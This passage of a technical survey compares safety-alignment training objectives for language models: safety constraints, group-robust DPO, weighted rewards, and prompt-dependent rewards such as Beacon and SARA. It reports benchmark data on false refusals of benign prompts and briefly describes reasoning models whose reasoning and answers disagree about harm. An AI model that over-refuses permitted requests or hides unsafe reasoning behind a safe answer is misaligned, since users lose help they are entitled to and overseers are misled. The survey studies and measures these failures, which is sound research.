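The method aims for stochastic dominance, meaning the new model is at least as safe as the reference model at every level $q$. The constraint does not guarantee this, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores levels where the new model is worse. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 5, while the new model's costs are −30 and 8. With equal weights, the integral is 15, which satisfies a requirement of 10 even though the unsafe half has become worse. Putting all the weight on the upper half would reduce the integral to zero, and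 the new model would fail the requirement.

Their results also favor giving more weight to the highest costs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds and used the cost model to judge the responses. Safe RLHF produced safe responses 93% of the time. RAD reached 97% when only the highest costs counted, 96% with three weightings that favored them less strongly, and 92% with equal weights. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini compared RAD's responses with Safe RLHF's. The version of RAD with exponentially increasing weights won 28% of the comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest.

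The version that considered only the highest costs earned a higher reward than Safe RLHF on fewer than half of the prompts. Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as the model being more cautious but less helpful, a tradeoff that may be worthwhile in medicine or law. They don't report whether the model refused more benign-sensitive prompts.

### Refusals that satisfy the constraint

None of these limits directly restricts false refusals. A model that refuses every request can satisfy a cap on harm, so only the helpfulness term rewards answering. Because that term averages over all prompts, it protects a rare group poorly.

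Suppose a helpful answer in the invented training set earns 5 more points of reward than a refusal. Refusing all 100 benign-sensitive prompts would lower the average reward by only 0.05. Raising the reward on each ordinary prompt by 0.056 would make up for it. If the refusals also lowered the average cost, Safe RLHF could favor them.

Nguyen and colleagues varied the safety penalty in BSO, a family of training losses that includes SafeDPO as a special case. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a penalty of 30 gave the best balance between helpfulness and safety. At 40 and above, the model seemed to avoid risky responses too much, and its helpfulness reward fell without any further gain in safety.

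In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight open base models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on a safety preference dataset and measured false refusals on 100 safe prompts from XSTest and 1,320 difficult prompts from OR-Bench. DPO and SafeDPO were among the best methods at resisting harmful requests, but both raised false refusals. IPO largely avoided the increase but made the models only slightly safer.

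SafeDPO's constraint therefore did not prevent over-refusal. It may not have caused it either, since ordinary DPO showed the same problem. The training data did little to encourage answers to benign-sensitive prompts. Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, which separately penalizes changes in the probability of each response, did better on both errors. But they tuned its settings partly on false refusals, while the other methods kept their default settings.

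### A second constraint for benign-sensitive prompts

A developer could address this weakness by limiting false refusals as well. The general formulation of Li and colleagues allows several constraints, each with its own threshold and multiplier. For the refusal problem, let $u(x,y)=1$ if a response gives harmful help and 0 otherwise, and let $f(x,y)=1$ if it is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The two-constraint problem is then

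$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}}\big[u(x,y)\big]\le d_{\text{harm}} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{ben}}}\big[f(x,y)\big]\le d_{\text{ben}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}$ contains the clearly harmful prompts and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ben}}$ the benign-sensitive ones. The developer might allow harmful compliance on 2% of the first group and false refusals on 5% of the second. Each average covers only one group, so good results on ordinary prompts can't offset failures in either group. Safety compensation is also impossible, because no response can score below zero.

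Each limit has a multiplier that follows the same rule as in Safe RLHF. Suppose harmful compliance is at 1%, false refusals are at 30%, and the step size is 10. The harm multiplier falls by 0.1, unless it is already zero, and the refusal multiplier rises by 2.5. If the model then becomes too permissive and harmful compliance reaches 6%, the harm multiplier rises by 0.4. This method provides the two-way correction that supporters of GR-DPO want and also lets the developer decide how much of each error to accept.

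A version without reinforcement learning could minimize the DPO loss on ordinary prompts while keeping the loss on each of the other groups below a set limit. This would require less compute, but the limits would be harder to interpret because a low DPO loss does not guarantee a low refusal rate.

Enforcing limits on rates requires reliable measurements. The developer has to label the groups, as in GR-DPO, and also detect refusals and harmful answers during training. With 100 benign-sensitive prompts and a true false-refusal rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the multiplier would often change because of noise.

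The model may also be unable to meet both limits. If it can't reliably distinguish "How do I kill a Python process?" from "How do I kill a person?", reducing one error will increase the other. GR-DPO would still produce a compromise between the groups, but with two constraints, the multipliers could keep rising without reaching a solution. The developer would then have to relax a limit or improve the model's ability to tell the prompts apart.

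## The case for weighted and prompt-dependent objectives

With a fixed weighted sum, the developer chooses how much helpfulness and harmlessness count, trains the model once, measures both kinds of error on new prompts, and changes the weights if the balance is wrong. The weighted sum sets no limits that the model might be unable to meet.

Supporters value this approach because it is simple and open. Training has a single objective, with no adversary or multiplier to tune. Developers express their judgement about which error matters more as a number that other people can see and dispute. GR-DPO also relies on a similar judgement, because it pushes the worst groups toward equal losses, but nobody has to state or defend it.

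### A weighted reward and a mixed dataset

With separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[w\,R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + (1-w)\,R_{\text{safe}}(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $w$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, most research on RLHF with several objectives uses a weighted sum of this kind. The formula resembles the one that Safe RLHF maximizes, except that the weight does not change during training.

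The simplest DPO counterpart replaces the two reward models with two preference datasets:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_{\text{help}}) + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}}).$$

A developer can get the same effect by drawing a share $w$ of the training pairs from the helpfulness data. A weighted objective with one term for each refusal group is GR-DPO with fixed group weights.

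The mixture and the weighted reward can give different results when both datasets cover the same pair of responses. Suppose the first response is 2 points more helpful but 4 points less safe, and both objectives have a weight of one half. The weighted reward is then 1 point higher for the second response, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the first a 27% chance of being preferred. The mixture instead averages the first response's chances of being preferred on helpfulness (88%) and on safety (2%), which gives 45%. It treats the responses as almost equally good because a probability can't fall below zero, however large the safety gap.

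*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) derives a DPO loss that does match the weighted reward. For a pair from the helpfulness data, it is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w}\big[\beta\,h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l) - (1-w)\big(R_{\text{safe}}(x,y_w)-R_{\text{safe}}(x,y_l)\big)\big]\Big).$$

MODPO adds a term that reduces the preference margin the model needs when the more helpful response is less safe. It still requires a trained safety reward model, and it trains a new language model for every choice of weights.

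### BFPO and the order of four kinds of response

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) combines preferences for safety and helpfulness into one ranking. The method, BFPO, puts safe and helpful responses first, followed by safe but unhelpful ones, then unsafe and unhelpful ones. Unsafe but helpful responses rank last because detailed harmful instructions do the most damage.

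Each training pair needs a label for which response is more helpful and a label for whether each response is safe. Let $y_h$ be the more helpful response and $y_u$ the less helpful one, with $I=1$ for a safe response and $I=0$ for an unsafe one. BFPO minimizes a squared loss like IPO's, but with a target that depends on safety:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\pi(x,y_h,y_u) - \frac{\tfrac32 I(y_h) - \tfrac12 I(y_u) - \alpha}{\tau}\Big)^2\Big].$$

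Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$ and $\tau=0.01$, which gives four targets:

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target margin for the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 100 |
| Safe | Safe | 50 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −50 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −100 |

For the Python-process question, an answer and a refusal are both safe, so the target is 50 in favor of answering. For "How do I kill a person?", the target is 100 in favor of refusing. Every margin starts at zero, so the loss initially pushes the second margin twice as hard. BFPO therefore has a fixed weight in favor of safety, written as a constant in the target. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without the shift $\alpha$, their loss has the same solution as reinforcement learning on a product of helpfulness and safety scores.

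They trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and the share of harmless responses to prompts that invite harmful content:

| Method | Training data | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Helpfulness only | 10.99 | 62.94% |
| DPO | Safety only | 4.34 | 96.91% |
| DPO | Both | 14.71 | 39.71% |
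| IPO | Both | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| BFPO | Both | 13.33 | 95.24% |

DPO on the mixed data produced more harmful responses than DPO with no safety data at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a mixture biases the model toward the helpfulness data. But IPO did far better on the same mixture, so the loss function must explain much of the failure. IPO is also the fairer baseline for BFPO because both use a squared loss, and BFPO's advantage shrinks to 5.5 percentage points when compared with IPO.

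The ranking may explain even less than that. With $\alpha=0$ and randomly mixed batches, BFPO produced 88.76% harmless responses, slightly fewer than IPO. Drawing equal numbers of helpfulness and safety pairs for each batch raised the harmless share to 92.87% but lowered the helpfulness score from 15.59 to 12.76.

### GAPO and the length of gradients

Weighting two reward models at 0.5 each does not guarantee them equal influence. If one model's scores vary ten times as much as the other's, its gradient will be about ten times as large and will dominate each training step. Li and colleagues correct for this in GAPO by rescaling the gradients.

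The starting point is an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which looks for a step that improves every objective at once. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Suppose the harmlessness gradient has length 10, the helpfulness gradient has length 1, and the two are at right angles. The algorithm gives helpfulness 99% of the weight, and both objectives then improve at the same rate. This weighting is a poor choice if helpfulness is already close to its best value.

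GAPO divides each gradient by its length before averaging. In the example, each objective then gets half the weight, and harmlessness improves ten times as fast. A variant, P-GAPO, lets the developer choose the weights for the rescaled gradients. This partly answers Agnihotri and colleagues' question about what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. The numbers are now shares of each training step and no longer depend on the scale of the reward models.

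Li and colleagues trained a version of Mistral-7B with GAPO and tested it on prompts from a safety dataset. The share of harmless responses rose from 69.2% to 83.8%, and the average helpfulness reward rose from 2.33 to 7.48. The older algorithm, without rescaling, scored 79.6% and 7.34. Safe RLHF scored 68.4% and 5.02, possibly because the starting model already nearly met the method's constraint, so the multiplier soon fell.

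Plain weighted sums remained competitive with P-GAPO, which did better in most cases when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6 but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. A developer who cares much more about one type of error than the other may therefore gain nothing from rescaling. The same reward models were used for training and for scoring the results. The main results also include no false-refusal rate, which matters because a model trained only for harmlessness scored 99.5% by refusing most prompts.

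### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, postpone the choice of weights until after training. They use DPO to train four copies of a base model: one toward helpful responses, one away from them, one toward harmless responses and one away from those. Subtracting the parameters of each "away" model from those of its "toward" model gives two preference vectors, $\phi_{\text{help}}$ and $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. The final model has parameters

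$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{safe}}\,\phi_{\text{safe}}.$$

If this model refuses too often, the developer can lower $\eta_{\text{safe}}$ and rebuild it within seconds, whereas correcting a model trained with a weighted loss requires another training run.

Liang and colleagues compared their method with BFPO, Safe RLHF and Reward Soup, which averages the parameters of models trained separately with reinforcement learning. They measured refusals on TruthfulQA, a set of harmless factual questions. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, with both scaling factors at 1, are:

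| Method | Helpfulness, GPT-4o score | Harmlessness, GPT-4o score | Refusals of harmless questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |

BFPO refused least but was the least harmless. Preference vectors were nearly as harmless as Safe RLHF, with about half as many refusals, so they offer a better compromise here. These refusal rates were measured on TruthfulQA, which consists mainly of ordinary prompts, and could be higher on benign-sensitive ones. Even on TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B refused 26.3% of the time when Liang and colleagues applied preference vectors to it.

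The training method for the four models also matters. When reinforcement learning replaced DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, the combined model got higher scores from automated reward models on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but it refused 69.8% of the harmless questions. A developer who adjusted the weights using only those scores would have chosen a model that refuses most harmless questions.

Liang and colleagues leave open how to choose the scaling factors. They tried several values on held-out data and settled on 1.

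### Separate rewards for harmful and benign prompts

The methods described so far apply the same weights to every prompt. Usefulness should count for a lot when someone asks how to kill a Python process, but for little when they ask how to kill a person. Prompt-dependent objectives use the category of each training prompt to choose the reward. As with refusal groups in GR-DPO, the category label is not included in the prompt.

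*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a method, Beacon. Beacon trains reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO groups responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above their group's average. It is unrelated to GR-DPO, despite the similar name.

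An automated reward model scores each response for safety $r_s$, usefulness $r_u$ and honesty $r_o$. With $\bar r$ as the mean of the three scores, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_s(y) & \text{if the prompt is harmful},\\ \min\big(r_s(y),\,\bar r(y)\big) & \text{if the prompt is benign.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a refusal of the Python question scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, and a good answer scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. A reward for safety alone would favor the refusal, but Beacon gives the answer a higher reward, 0.8 compared with 0.6. The mean alone would also favor the answer. The minimum matters when a response is useful but unsafe. A response with scores of 0.3, 1.0 and 1.0 has a mean of 0.77 but a reward of only 0.3. Because this minimum compares scores for a single response, it gives no extra weight to a group of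 prompts with poor results.

Beacon also adds a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the original model on benign prompts, but leaves it free to change its responses to harmful ones. This works well if the original model rarely refused benign prompts, as it did here. If it already refused many, the penalty would help preserve those refusals.

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a harmful prompt if all the sampled responses are equally unsafe, because none is better than average. With a 1% chance of a safe response and eight samples, this happens about 92% of the time. Beacon's third component therefore trains the model to imitate a safe reference response to each harmful prompt.

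Chen and colleagues tested four models. The table gives error rates in percent for two of them on two sets of harmful prompts and the safe half of XSTest. ThinkSafe, the strongest baseline overall, fine-tunes a model on safe responses that it generated itself:

| Model | Method | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, WildJailbreak | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.05 | 38.35 | 0.40 |
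| | DPO | 31.89 | 34.90 | 2.00 |
| | GRPO | 27.74 | 30.10 | 2.00 |
| | ThinkSafe | 9.14 | 7.35 | 1.20 |
| | Beacon | 3.99 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill-8B | None | 52.33 | 49.70 | 0.40 |
| | GRPO | 18.77 | 12.40 | 25.60 |
| | ThinkSafe | 27.08 | 21.15 | 1.60 |
| | Beacon | 20.93 | 3.10 | 0.40 |

The DeepSeek results best support prompt-dependent training. GRPO greatly reduced harmful compliance but made the model refuse a quarter of the safe prompts, and Beacon avoided nearly all of those refusals. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe had the same false-refusal rate as Beacon without a category-specific reward. Each starting model refused only one of the 250 safe prompts, so the test could not show that Beacon corrects existing over-refusal. Chen and colleagues did not use OR-Bench, on which current models often do much worse.

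They also tested Qwen3-8B with parts of the method removed. With neither the category-specific reward nor the benign-only penalty, false refusals were 14.4%. The reward alone reduced them to 6.6%, the penalty alone to 7.8%, and both together to 1.2%. These figures suggest that the two parts help about equally, but they don't fit the reported average error, which is 2.36% for the version with 14.4% false refusals. If that average covers the same four tests as in the main results, the false refusals alone would bring it to at least 3.6%.

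### SARA

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (September 2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, switch rewards because they found that reasoning models often plan a harmful answer and then refuse, or recognize the danger and then comply. Their method, SARA, rewards safe reasoning as well as a safe answer.

For harmful prompts, the reward is

$$R_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac12\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\Big(1-\frac{k}{N}\Big) + \tfrac12\,R_{\text{answer}}.$$

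One score measures the safety of the reasoning and another the safety of the answer, each between 0 and 1. The reasoning score depends on $k$, the number of sentences before the first one that recognizes the harmful intent and turns away from it, out of $N$ sentences of reasoning. If $k = 4$ and $N = 20$, the score keeps 80% of its value. If no sentence recognizes the intent and turns away, the score is 0.

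For benign prompts, the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Another language model rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the answer refuses, and the reward is 1 minus a tenth of that rating. SARA therefore penalizes false refusals directly, while Beacon penalizes them through a low usefulness score.

Zhou and colleagues trained two DeepSeek reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign prompts that tend to draw refusals. The main baseline, RECAP, uses the same prompts but rewards only the safety of the final answer on harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to harmful prompts from the SafeChain dataset and an automated judge's helpfulness scores on two tests of false refusal, with higher scores better:

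| Model | Method | Safe answers | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 79.8 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| | RECAP | 98.8 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| | SARA | 95.4 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2-14B | None | 64.0 | 97.8 | 92.7 |
| | RECAP | 96.6 | 99.6 | 93.0 |
| | SARA | 95.0 | 96.8 | 93.8 |

On Qwen3-8B, which started with many false refusals, SARA reduced both false refusals and unsafe answers, and did far better than RECAP on benign prompts. But it gave unsafe answers to 4.6% of the harmful prompts, compared with 1.2% for RECAP. On the larger model, which had few false refusals to begin with, RECAP was safer and more helpful on OR-Bench, while SARA was slightly ahead on XSTest. When Zhou and colleagues tested parts of the reward separately, they varied only the harmful-prompt formula and reported only safety scores, so it remains unclear how much the benign reward contributed.

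SARA rewards reasoning about danger only when the prompt is harmful, so a model could learn to refuse whenever it reasons about danger. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) addresses this by also rewarding this kind of reasoning on benign prompts, if the model concludes that the request is harmless and then answers it.

### When one group falls behind

Supporters of these methods concede that someone has to pick the weights. Even methods that seem automatic rely on chosen values, including the constants in BFPO's target, the halves in SARA's reward and the strength of Beacon's benign-only penalty. Searching for good weights by trying every split in steps of 0.1 takes 9 training runs for two datasets and 36 for three prompt groups. Preference vectors avoid the extra runs, but the developer still has to test each combination.

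Fixed weights do not respond when a group falls behind during training. Suppose the three refusal groups have equal weights and the benign-sensitive loss rises from 0.90 to 1.50. DPO already emphasizes pairs that the model gets wrong, and that factor would rise from 0.59 to 0.78, but the group's weight would stay at one third. GR-DPO would raise the group's weight as well. GAPO's weights change during training, but they depend on the gradients rather than the number of errors.

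Kim and Kumar (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. On harmful prompts, they rewarded a model both for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for still giving a safe answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness. The safety of the answers soon stopped improving, but the reward for harmful reasoning kept changing the model. All prompts shared one KL penalty, and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts, which worsened over-refusal.

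Kim and Kumar solved this without adaptive group weights. They applied each reward only to the part of the response it concerned and skipped responses whose answers gave no further signal. Their final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer benign-sensitive prompts, compared with 0.892 for a model trained on final answers alone. But the measure is a quadratic mean, which favors uneven results. A model that resisted every attack but refused every benign-sensitive prompt would score 0.71, slightly more than one that scored 0.70 on both.

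Adjusting the weights after training also works only if the developer measures both errors. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts and changed how strongly DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. On Qwen2-7B, safe responses to a set of harmful requests rose from 84.0% with DPO to 92.0% with their method. But they used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so their tests don't show whether the model had begun to refuse the Python question.

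## Whether the objectives differ in more than how they set weights

At each step, GR-DPO, a safety constraint and a fixed weighted sum all train the model on a weighted combination of objectives. If fixed weights could always produce the same model as the other two methods, the three would differ only in how they set the weights. Optimization theory supports this view under conditions that language-model training mostly doesn't meet.

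### Worst-group training as a constrained problem

Write $L_g$ for the DPO loss on group $g$. Minimizing the highest of these losses is the same as finding the lowest ceiling $t$ that every group can stay under:

$$\min_{\pi,\,t} \; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_g \le t \;\text{ for every group } g.$$

Worst-group training is therefore itself a constrained problem. All groups share one limit, and the algorithm finds it instead of the developer choosing it.

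The usual way to handle constraints is the Lagrangian, which adds each group's excess over its limit to the objective, multiplied by a weight that can't be negative:

$$t + \sum_g \alpha_g (L_g - t) \;=\; \sum_g \alpha_g L_g + t\Big(1-\sum_g \alpha_g\Big).$$

Because $t$ can take any value, this expression has a finite minimum only if the weights sum to 1. The terms in $t$ then cancel, leaving the weighted sum that GR-DPO uses.

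Now take a safety constraint in its DPO form, which minimizes the ordinary loss $L_{\text{ord}}$ while keeping each other group's loss below a chosen limit $d_g$. Its Lagrangian is also a weighted sum of group losses, minus a term that doesn't depend on the model:

| Objective | Lagrangian | What moves the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss | $\sum_g \alpha_g L_g$, with $\sum_g \alpha_g = 1$ | Each group's loss compared with the others |
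| Safety constraint | $L_{\text{ord}} + \sum_g \lambda_g L_g - \sum_g \lambda_g d_g$ | Each group's loss compared with its limit |

### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single adjustable parameter $s$, its tendency to refuse prompts with suspicious wording. At $s=0$ it answers them all, and at $s=1$ it refuses them all. Let the loss be $(1-s)^2$ on clearly harmful prompts and $s^2$ on benign-sensitive ones.

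Worst-group training sets $s=0.5$, where both losses are 0.25. Any other value would raise one of them, so if a developer required both losses to stay below 0.20, no setting would work.

Now suppose the developer caps the harmful loss at 0.04 and minimizes the benign-sensitive loss. The cap requires $s$ to be at least 0.8, so the best choice is exactly 0.8, with a benign-sensitive loss of 0.64. At that point, the slopes of the two terms in the Lagrangian must cancel:

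$$2s = \lambda \cdot 2(1-s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{s}{1-s} = 4.$$

Harmful loss counts four times as much as benign-sensitive loss. Dividing both weights by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2, and a fixed weighted sum with those weights has its minimum at the same point. A harmful weight of $w$ always gives $s=w$ here, so a weighted sum can reproduce the solution under any cap. Equal weights reproduce the worst-group solution.

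The multiplier also measures how quickly the benign-sensitive loss falls as the cap is loosened. Raising the cap from 0.04 to 0.05 lowers that loss by about 0.037, nearly four times the change in the cap.

### What the equivalence needs

The example works because both losses are convex, the optimization is exact, and all three methods use the same losses. Sagawa and colleagues prove more generally that if the loss is convex in the parameters, some fixed mixture of the groups has the worst-group solution among its minimizers. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the counterpart for constraints, with the multipliers as the weights. The weighted sum may have other minimizers that break the limit, unless the main objective is strictly convex.

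A language model's loss isn't convex in its parameters, but the problem becomes convex if training can set the probability of every response freely. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this to turn constrained alignment into training with a fixed weight. Let $r$ be the reward and $h$ the amount by which a response's safety score exceeds the required average. The correct multiplier minimizes

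$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(r+\lambda h)/\beta}\big]\Big].$$

This formula requires only scored responses from the reference model, so the developer can find $\lambda$ before training and then train once on the reward $r+\lambda h$. With a different multiplier, the model would generally miss the limit or be less helpful than it could be. Li and colleagues, who proposed the predicted updates that damp oscillating multipliers, object that the formula assumes an ideal policy that a real network may not be able to represent.

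Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, prove a similar result for worst-group training. If the model can represent any bounded function, training on one fixed mixture of the groups solves the worst-group problem. The right mixture is the one whose lowest achievable loss is highest. Their method estimates this mixture by first fitting a separate model to each group. With decision-tree models on tabular data, it raised test accuracy by 2.3% to 5.9% over balancing the groups equally when the groups' labels differed moderately.

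### When no fixed weight works

Without convexity, a weighted sum may be unable to reach the solution at all. An example from Ramirez and colleagues can be restated in terms of refusals. Let $x$ run from 0, where the model refuses everything, to $\pi/2$, where it answers everything. The harmful loss is $\sin x$ and the benign-sensitive loss is $\cos x$, so the weighted sum is

$$\cos x + c\,\sin x.$$

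If the weight $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the model answers everything, and if $c$ is above 1, it is at 0, where the model refuses everything. At exactly 1, both extremes are equally good, and no weight gives a result in between. However, capping the harmful loss at 0.2 gives $x\approx0.20$, and worst-group training gives $\pi/4$, where both losses are 0.71. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which the highest loss is 0.6 for the worst-group solution and 1.0 for the solution to any weighted sum.

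Letting the weights change doesn't solve this by itself. Ramirez and colleagues report that ordinary alternating updates didn't converge on their example and that they had to damp the changes in the multiplier. GR-DPO would have the same difficulty, because its weighted loss pushes the model toward an extreme whatever the current weights are.

A developer could do better in this example by flipping a coin for each prompt to choose between a model that always answers and one that always refuses. Both expected losses would be 0.5, compared with 0.71 for the best single setting. Choosing randomly between models allows trade-offs that no single setting can achieve, which makes the problem convex again. Many guarantees for constrained training therefore apply to a random choice among models saved throughout training. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and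 Ribeiro, 2024) calls this random choice impractical.

Large networks may come close to the convex case. In *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that, under mild conditions, a constrained problem over all functions has the same optimal value as its Lagrangian form, even when the losses aren't convex. The remaining gap comes from the network's limited flexibility and from finite data. Elenter and colleagues bound how far the constraint values can differ from those of the ideal solution. Their bound shrinks as the network becomes more flexible but grows with the multipliers, so it guarantees less when the limit on harm is very strict.

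Such results also assume that training finds the best model for the final multipliers. In a fairness experiment by Elenter and colleagues, the model violated at least one constraint on 85% of the iterations shown, even after accuracy had settled. A developer who stopped at an arbitrary step would probably have ended up with a model that violated a constraint.

### Differences that come from training

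Two objectives with the same ideal solution can still produce different models if training stops early. In a constrained run, the multiplier usually starts at zero, so the run doesn't penalize harmful answers at first, whereas a run with fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 penalizes them from the first step.

The weights hardly matter once a network has trained long enough to fit every training example. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks fully on the celebrity photographs, group DRO did no better on the worst group than ordinary training. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ordinary training.

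The objectives may also differ in what they measure. GR-DPO computes losses on fixed pairs of responses, while Safe RLHF scores responses that the current model writes. A multiplier of 4 on the Safe RLHF cost therefore doesn't correspond to a weight of 4 on a DPO loss.

The effect of a fixed weight on scores for generated text can also change as the model does. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) shows that a small training step improves an objective if, across the model's current responses, its reward has a positive covariance with the weighted total. Suppose helpfulness has a variance of 1, harmlessness has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. With equal weights, the covariance of helpfulness with the total is $0.5\times1-0.5\times1.5=-0.25$, so helpfulness would fall even though it has half the weight. The variances and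 covariance change during training, so the same weights might raise helpfulness at one stage and lower it at another.

### Fixed and moving weights in experiments

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the moving multiplier.

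A fixed weight might still have matched it, because the right value may lie between those tested. Ramirez and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Of the 20 fixed weights they tried, a weight of 1 gave an average of 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave at least 75%. The moving multiplier reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried, and its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. In that case, the advantage of a constraint would be that it needs fewer training runs. The saving can be substantial, since finding a good fixed weight took seven full runs in another of their examples.

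Pandit and colleagues compared a fixed weight of 30 with one that varied between 3 and 10. The fixed weight brought every response, including responses to jailbreaks, below their threshold for unsafe content, but also greatly lowered the helpfulness scores of safe answers. Since 30 is far above the varying weight's range, the comparison mainly shows the effect of an excessive weight.

Sagawa and colleagues provide better evidence for adaptive weights. They compared group DRO with weighting groups by the inverse of their size, and tuned both methods. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on birds, 88.9% on celebrities and 77.7% on sentence pairs, compared with 88.0%, 83.3% and 64.8% for inverse-size weighting. On the sentence pairs, inverse-size weighting did slightly worse than no weighting. Other fixed weights might have done better, but a developer would have had to find them.

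The choice of language model may matter as much as the choice of method. Lu and Jiang trained models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly, using nine ways of combining the objectives, including a fixed weighted sum, a moving multiplier and a smoothed worst-case objective. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight methods improved concision and clarity but lost accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, seven improved all three, and among the methods that learned, only the fixed weighted sum sacrificed one objective for the others. Adaptive weights therefore helped on Qwen3-1.7B but made little difference to the pattern on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

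### Equal losses, a limit or an exchange rate

The objectives differ most clearly when the problem changes. Return to the example with the parameter $s$, and suppose the developer adds harder benign-sensitive prompts, so that their loss becomes $4s^2$. The developer keeps the same settings and trains again:

| Objective | Old $s$ | New $s$ | New harmful loss | New benign-sensitive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
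| Worst-group loss | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Harmful loss at most 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 2.56 |
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

When benign-sensitive prompts get harder, worst-group training keeps the two losses equal, so the model becomes less cautious about harmful prompts. The constraint holds harmful loss at the chosen limit, so only benign-sensitive loss rises. The weighted sum keeps the trade-off at four units of benign-sensitive loss for one unit of harmful loss, and both losses rise.

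Equal losses are hard to justify if one type of error does more damage than the other. Suppose a harmful answer does ten times as much damage as a false refusal, and the losses roughly measure how often each error occurs. If harmful and benign-sensitive prompts were equally common, minimizing total damage in the original example would give $s=0.91$. If benign-sensitive prompts were 20 times as common, it would give $s=0.33$. Worst-group training gives 0.5 in both cases because it doesn't account for damage or frequency.

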